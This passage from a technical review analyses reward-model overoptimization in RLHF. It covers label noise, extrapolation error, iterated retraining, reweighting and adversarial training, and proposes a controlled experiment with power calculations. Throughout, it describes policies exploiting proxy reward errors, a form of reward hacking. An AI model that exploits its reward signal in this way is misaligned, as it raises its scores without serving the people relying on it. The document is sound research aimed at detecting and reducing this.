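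Noisy labels barely changed the shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues redrew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, and retrained the two smaller proxies. The law still fitted, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. The wrong labels may still have done harm, because the peaks can fit a curve of this form even if it is lower or flatter than before. For the smallest proxy, log M now fitted slightly better than √(log M).

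Two features of the design weaken the link between the fit and the theory. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain from more data may therefore come mostly from better generalization to new prompts rather than from more accurate reward estimates for high-scoring responses. The number of updates also grew with M, because training made a single pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update. The smallest run made one update and the largest 500. Repeated passes did not improve Gao and colleagues' proxies, but a single update may well be too few.

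None of the test prompts appeared in training, so the training comparisons included none of the test responses. If gold scores were independent across responses, the proxies could not have learned anything useful about the test responses' scores. They succeed because similar responses tend to have similar quality, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well the data generalize across prompts. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment supports the shape of the law better than the argument behind it.

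### Why running out of data should flatten the curve, not bend it down

In the theory, the proxy score is a response's expected gold score given all the labels. The response an optimizer selects therefore has an expected gold score equal to its proxy score. A larger KL budget can only raise the proxy score or leave it unchanged, so the average gold score never falls. It levels off when the labels provide no more information for finding better responses.

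A decline therefore means that the trained proxy differs from this ideal one. Wrong labels or too few comparisons can't produce a decline by themselves, because the proxy must also fail to discount estimates with large errors. Suppose gold scores are standard normal, and the reward model estimates one response at 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 and another at 2.5 with an error variance of 4. Discounting for error gives expected gold scores of 1.2 and 0.5 (derived here). Best-of-n picks the second response if it uses the raw estimates and the first if it uses the discounted ones.

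A well-calibrated reward model produces a plateau when its data run out, whichever kind of error limits it. A decline requires errors of uneven size that the reward model ignores. Thin coverage is an obvious source of such errors, although a mistaken belief about the shape of uniform noise could also cause a decline. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget that grows faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but their mathematics implies only wasted effort, so the warning depends on how real reward models behave.

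Extra data can also help distinguish two causes of a plateau. More comparisons of the same kind should raise a plateau caused by the labels, but will not raise one that occurs because the base policy cannot produce anything better, as when gold scores have a hard maximum.

### What the fitted formula predicts for repeated retraining

Developers often train the policy for a while, collect new labels comparing its current outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), relabelling too rarely lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable, while relabelling too often wastes information in the labels.

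Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this procedure from their reinforcement learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Split a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, each with a fresh reward model. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gold gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Retraining adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged, so the paper concludes that fresh data repairs only the loss from extrapolation.

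The formula implies that each added round gains less if the total distance stays fixed. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is βd. Two rounds over the same distance give 1.69 times that score, three give 2.10 times and four give 2.39 times (derived here). But if the developer runs every round to its own peak, each round adds the same βd. An experimenter who sees shrinking gains therefore needs to know which procedure was used.

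The assumptions of additive distances and a constant α are both shaky. Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add because they observed that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d grow at a roughly constant rate. That pattern describes growth within a single run, and the policy may move differently after the reward model changes. A constant α is harder to defend if the developer pools old and new comparisons, because the reward model should become less noisy as the dataset grows. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short, and they left the minimum length to later research.

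### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy (Pythia, 410 million parameters), proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In each round they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy to 1,000 instructions, had the gold model label them, trained a new proxy, and optimized a policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

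In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at equally high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. The improvements shrank after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarizes the result as slower overoptimization with diminishing gains.

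The most informative comparison is between the three ways of assembling the training data. In all three, policy training restarted from the original model each round.

| Data for the fourth proxy | Number of comparisons | Gold score at high KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Stays positive |
| Fixed-size sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Stays positive, slightly better than latest only |
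| All rounds together | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row isolates coverage better than any other published result on retraining. The first-round and fourth-round proxies were trained on the same number of comparisons, labeled by the same gold model, but only the first-round proxy allowed the collapse. The main difference was that the later comparisons came from an optimized policy. However, this is the only configuration with as few as four seeds. Retraining prevented the collapse even though both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so no optimized response was compared directly with an ordinary one.

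The advantage of using all 4,000 comparisons is harder to interpret, since it combines more data with wider coverage. A proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have shown how much quantity alone contributes. Prompt variety seems to matter little, since the gold score improved only slightly when Wolf and colleagues made sure that each prompt appeared only once in the fixed-size sample. Averaging the proxies from all the rounds did not make up for leaving out the old data at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million it came close to training on all the data.

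The researchers also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores after giving both the same mean and variance. The mismatch was smallest when the policy's outputs resembled those in the proxy's training data, and it rose again at higher KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. This is the pattern the extremal account predicts. However, the measure doesn't compare the two scores for each response, so a proxy that ranked every response backwards could show no mismatch if the scores were symmetrically distributed.

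Only the runs that continued from the previous round's policy are relevant to the prediction of βd log k, because distances can accumulate only in those runs. In them, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left the later rounds little variety to learn from. When the policy restarted from the original model with the same rule for sampling data, it improved in every round. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policy weights gave steady gains on average, but the most heavily overoptimized seeds still did not recover.

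This failure does not refute the formula, because the prediction concerns rounds that divide up a fixed distance, and here every round ran for 6,000 steps. As shown earlier, the formula predicts a loss for any round that goes beyond 2.7 times its peak distance, and more such rounds add more losses. The collapse does count against the assumption of constant coefficients, since a policy that has lost its variety does not respond to a new reward model as the original policy did. The narrowing gap in the restarted runs also counts against this assumption, because it suggests that the later reward models were more robust. Wolf and colleagues do not report α and β round by round, so the logarithmic gain remains untested.

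Fresh labels also need to come from a judge that doesn't share the policy's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that when policy and evaluator adapt to each other without outside human preferences, they can settle on the same shortcuts. In that case, adding new responses improves the training data's coverage but not the quality of its labels.

### Reweighting old comparisons and adding adversarial ones

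A developer can also change how much each training example counts without collecting new data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the original comparisons during training to give more weight to responses more typical of the current policy. The policy trained against the corrected reward models reached a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, which stagnated.

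Both cases used the same labels and the same amount of data, so the gain cannot come from averaging out more label noise. Reweighting makes noise worse because it puts most of the weight on fewer comparisons. If a developer reweights 90,000 base-policy pairs so that both responses look like best-of-n winners, the result is only about as precise as 3,200 ordinary pairs at n = 10 and 36 at n = 100 (derived here). An improvement despite the added noise suggests errors that depend on where the policy's responses lie.

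Thin coverage isn't necessarily the cause, since the same paper argues that ordinary training may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited data. In the straight-line example, a reward model that is too simple to fit everywhere fits best where most of its data are. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency. More data of the same kind would not fix it, but reweighting moves the good fit to where the policy is. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a related approach, continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. The policy learned faster and achieved a higher true reward than with an unadapted reward model.

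Adversarial examples target the reward model's mistakes more directly than ordinary policy outputs do. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* searched for such examples and added them to the training data. The resulting policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, but their best gold score was only slightly higher. If coverage had been the only problem, the later peak would probably have been clearly higher too. The small gain suggests that something else, perhaps ordinary noise or the limits of the policy, was also holding the gold score down. The amount of adversarial data also mattered, and the paper suggests that too much of it causes overfitting because the examples resemble one another.

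## A combined experiment and how to read its results

The experiments above each vary one or two of the factors that could separate noise from extrapolation error. Their results are hard to combine because the experiments used different models, gold judges and sample sizes. The design proposed below varies three factors together. No published study appears to have run all of it, but several have run parts.

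### Eight arms and a control

The experiment crosses three factors with two settings each, which gives eight arms.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The gold model's labels, unchanged | The same labels with 25% flipped at random |
| Training data | Pairs of base-policy responses only | The same pairs plus comparisons of optimized with base-policy responses |
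| Optimizer | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |

The arm without optimized responses should receive an equal number of extra base-policy pairs, so that the two data settings differ in coverage but not in quantity. The optimized responses come from policies trained in a preliminary round. Each noise setting needs its own preliminary round, because a reward model trained on flipped labels probably has different weaknesses from one trained on clean labels.

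Everything else should stay the same across arms. When Aouad and colleagues compared clean with noisy labels, they fixed the model's starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the evaluation responses, so that only the labels differed. All the best-of-n arms can share one pool of base-policy responses, scored once by the gold model. The same pool also supplies the matched-noise control, which replaces the trained proxy with the gold score plus enough independent noise to match the proxy's accuracy.

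At every value of n and every saved checkpoint, the experimenter records five quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Average on held-out prompts, in units of its spread on base-policy responses | Whether optimization is still working |
| Gold score | Average on the same prompts | The size and timing of any decline |
| KL divergence | The formula for best-of-n; the average log-ratio for reinforcement learning | How far the policy has moved |
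| Gold score at equal proxy score | Optimized minus base-policy responses to the same prompt | A changed relation between proxy and gold |
| A second reward model's score | Average on the same responses | Errors specific to the first model |

The KL divergence is easy to misestimate. Under PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated it as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, because the plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. The squared version is accurate only when the policies are close. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed, a true divergence of K nats produces an estimate of K + K²/2 (derived here), so 10 nats would be estimated as 60, and an estimate of 150 would correspond to about 16. The error is much smaller if the estimate is summed token by token. The plain average is the better choice for this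 experiment because, with 1,000 responses, its standard error is only about 0.14 nats at a divergence of 10.

### The parts that researchers have run

| Study | Label noise | Data from optimized policies | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | None, 25% or 35% flipped | No | Best-of-n and PPO |
| Wen and colleagues | Ten different shares flipped | No | Best-of-n and PPO |
| Aouad and colleagues | None or Bradley-Terry draws | No | Best-of-n and ideal reweighting |
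| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | None or 15% flipped | No | PPO and variants |
| Wolf and colleagues | None | Yes | PPO |

No study in this list crossed label noise with data source, so it is unknown whether comparisons of optimized responses help as much when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

In a smaller comparison, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on clean preferences and another on noisy ones, then ran PPO against each. The gold score kept improving with the clean model but declined late in training with the noisy one, and the resulting policies had win rates of 74.3% and 48.7% respectively. The policy trained against the noisy model also moved further from its starting point, so comparing the two at equal training steps mixes the effects of reward model quality and amount of optimization.

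### Noise and extrapolation together

A toy case shows why the arms need careful reading (all its numbers are derived here). Take the curved reward from earlier, in which quality rises with a feature f and then falls, and add independent normal noise z with variance 1 to the proxy:

r̂ = f + z  and  r = f − 0.3(f² − 1)

The proxy now extrapolates wrongly and is noisy as well. Its standard deviation is √2. Among responses whose proxy score is s standard deviations above average, f is normally distributed with mean s/√2 and variance 1/2. If the best-of-n winner's s has mean m and variance v, its average gold score is

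m/√2 − 0.15(m² + v − 1)

Without noise, it is m − 0.3(m² + v − 1). Noise therefore reduces the gain from selection (the first term) by 29% and the loss from extrapolation (the second term) by half.

The table compares four proxies for the same gold score. The "noise only" proxy is the matched-noise control for the combined proxy. It equals gold plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.94, which gives it the same pairwise accuracy as the combined proxy, 74.5%.

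| n | Perfect proxy | Noise only | Extrapolation only | Both | Both, if the losses simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 60,000 | 1.13 | 0.99 | −0.93 | 0.42 | −1.07 |

The losses from noise and extrapolation do not add, because noise weakens the optimization. At n = 1,000 the winner's average f is 2.3 with noise and 3.2 without it, so the noisy proxy has not yet pushed as far into the region where quality falls. Subtracting the "both" column from the "extrapolation only" column therefore gives a loss from noise of 0.2 at n = 10 but −0.5 at n = 1,000, which could be misread as noise improving the reward model. Comparing peak gold scores is more sensible and shows that noise does a little harm. The peak is 0.95 with noise, near n = 80, and 1.04 without it, near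 n = 16.

Fitted coefficients are misleading in the same way. When I fit αd − βd² to the values at n = 10 and n = 1,000, noise lowers α from 1.55 to 1.04 and β from 0.58 to 0.28. Anyone who takes β as a measure of extrapolation error would think that adding noise had roughly halved that error, although the relation between f and quality is unchanged.

The combined proxy beats its matched-noise control at n = 10 and n = 100, but under stronger optimization it falls below the control, by 0.1 at n = 1,000 and almost 0.6 at n = 60,000. A study that stopped at a few hundred draws would show no sign of extrapolation error.

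The same noise affects reinforcement learning differently. If the policy behaves like the ideal KL-penalized one, raising the average of f to μ without changing its spread, its average gold score is μ − 0.3μ², which peaks at 0.83 when μ = 1.67. Text-specific noise, which the policy cannot learn, does not change this curve. The late decline in *Two Minds Better Than One* therefore suggests that the noisy labels gave the reward model errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

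### From patterns to mechanisms

| Pattern in the results | Likeliest explanation | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The trained proxy's gold curve matches its noise control at every n, and extra base-policy pairs help as much as optimized ones | Regressional effect | Extrapolation error may appear beyond the largest n |
| Gold falls below the control at high n, and optimized pairs close the gap much better than extra base-policy pairs | Extremal effect | Coverage may be thin, or the reward model may be too simple to fit every region |
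| Gold declines, and so does the control with shuffled errors | Heavy-tailed or otherwise irregular noise | The sample may contain too few extreme errors to be sure |
| Gold falls below the control whatever the data, and the second reward model confirms most of the gain | An error shared by all the reward models | The gold judge may be the one that is wrong |
| Best-of-n matches the control, but reinforcement learning gives lower gold at equal proxy score | The policy learned features that raise the score without improving quality | It may instead have reached kinds of response that the base policy rarely writes |
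| Flipped labels lower gold at small n and delay the peak under best-of-n, but hardly affect reinforcement learning | Text-specific noise on top of extrapolation error | Subtraction cannot give the size of either |
| Flipped labels bring the decline forward under both optimizers | Label errors that the reward model turned into learnable mistakes | The added error may be larger where data are sparse, which mixes the two effects |
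| Gold rises in every arm | None can be identified | The experiment may have stopped too early |

Training a larger proxy on the same comparisons can resolve the ambiguity in the second row. If the original proxy was too simple, the larger one should perform much better. If coverage was thin, the improvement should be much smaller, because the training data still lacks the needed comparisons. This test works best with clean labels, since a more flexible network can also memorize wrong ones.

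The published results best fit the second-to-last row. Coste and colleagues found that flipped labels made overoptimization under best-of-n easier to observe, the opposite of the delay in the toy case.

### How many prompts and seeds

The combined proxy fell 0.1 below its control at n = 1,000, so the experiment should be able to detect a gold difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. That requires the true difference to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84), so the measured difference can have a variance of at most

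(0.1 / 2.8)² = 0.00127

Suppose gold scores have variance 1 and the experimenter tests both arms on the same prompts. If the two arms' scores on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has variance 1, so about 785 prompts (1/0.00127) are enough. With different prompts for each arm, the experimenter needs 1,570 per arm.

Under best-of-n, reusing one pool of N responses per prompt, sorted by proxy score, helps at moderate n. The estimate that Coste and colleagues used averages over all possible subsets of size n:

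average gold = Σ [ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) ] × (gold score of the i-th response from the bottom)

where the sum runs from i = n to N and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When n is large but well below N, this is about as precise as averaging 2N/n separate responses per prompt (derived here). With N = 12,500, that means about 250 at n = 100 and 25 at n = 1,000. At n = N, only one response per prompt counts. Reuse doesn't remove the differences between prompts, so the experiment still needs several hundred of them.

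Adding prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. Among the largest summary reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Under normal noise, this spread would make the gold gain from best-of-1,000 vary by about 0.06 standard deviations between reward models (derived here). Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. With that many, prompts contribute 0.0005 of the permitted variance of 0.00127, and keeping the variance from training runs within the remainder takes about 11 seeds per arm. Detecting whether one factor changes another's effect by 0.1 takes about 4,000 prompts and 21 seeds per arm.

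Published PPO comparisons typically use three to eight seeds, so they can miss differences of this size. Reinforcement learning also adds variation from run to run, so 11 is an optimistic figure. An experimenter with a limited budget would do better to cut checkpoints or skip the weakest levels of optimization than to cut seeds.

How researchers combine seeds also matters. Wolf and colleagues grouped checkpoints with similar KL divergence and averaged the gold scores within each group. At high divergence, a group can contain only the runs that drifted that far. If those are also the worst runs, the average curve bends down even though most policies' gold scores never declined. Plotting each seed separately avoids this.

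### Running it with human raters

Without a gold model, people have to supply both the training labels and the final judgments. The experimenter can't switch label noise off, but can measure it by asking the same person to judge the same pair twice. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other, the two answers agree with probability

A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε),  so  ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

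Few published studies report how often people make the same choice when they judge a pair of responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The next table lists error rates derived here from this and other agreement rates.

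| Who judged the pair twice | Agreement | Implied error rate per label |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, all pairs | 68.0% | 20% |
| Same person, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 15% |
| Same person, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% |
| Different people, range cited by Coste and colleagues | 60–75% | 28–15% |
| Different people, *TaP* (2025) | Nearly 80% | About 11% |

With sampling error alone, the 20% figure could be anywhere from 12% to 31%, and the true uncertainty is wider because only ten people took part. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which apparently counted as a disagreement and would make the estimate too high. Still, if individuals are this inconsistent, much of the disagreement between people may come from that inconsistency rather than from differences in taste.

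Coste and colleagues chose to flip 25% of labels because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But two annotators who each err independently on 15% of pairs will disagree on about a quarter of them. By the same calculation, flipping 25% of labels corresponds to 37.5% disagreement, near the noisy end of the published range. Real errors also aren't uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

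An experimenter can collect the repeat judgments using the procedure from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Its annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, and also judged pairs of identical responses as an attention check. They rated similarity, so their high consistency may not carry over to preference judgments. About 1,000 repeats would estimate an error rate of 20% to within 2.4 percentage points (derived here).

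To vary label noise, the experimenter can have five people label each pair, then train one reward model on the majority labels and another on a single label per pair drawn from the five. If each person is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. Both models see the same responses, so only the label noise differs.

The final evaluation uses the earlier test, which compares optimized and base-policy responses with nearly equal proxy scores. To correct the measured win rate for rater errors, the experimenter divides its distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the rater error rate. With ε = 20%, a measured win rate of 46% for the optimized responses implies a true rate of about 43%. The experimenter should measure ε on these same pairs, because raters are less consistent when two responses are close in quality.

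Human comparisons need larger samples than gold scores do. If gold scores are normal with variance 1, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations gives a win rate of only 52.8%. Detecting that advantage with the same 80% chance takes about 2,500 comparisons if the raters are always right and about 6,900 if they are wrong 20% of the time (derived here). A small team could reasonably settle for detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which cuts both figures to about a quarter.

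Repeated labels reveal inconsistency but not bias. Someone who always prefers the longer answer makes the same choice every time, and five such people vote unanimously. Including prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, would show whether the optimized policy is winning votes with worse answers.
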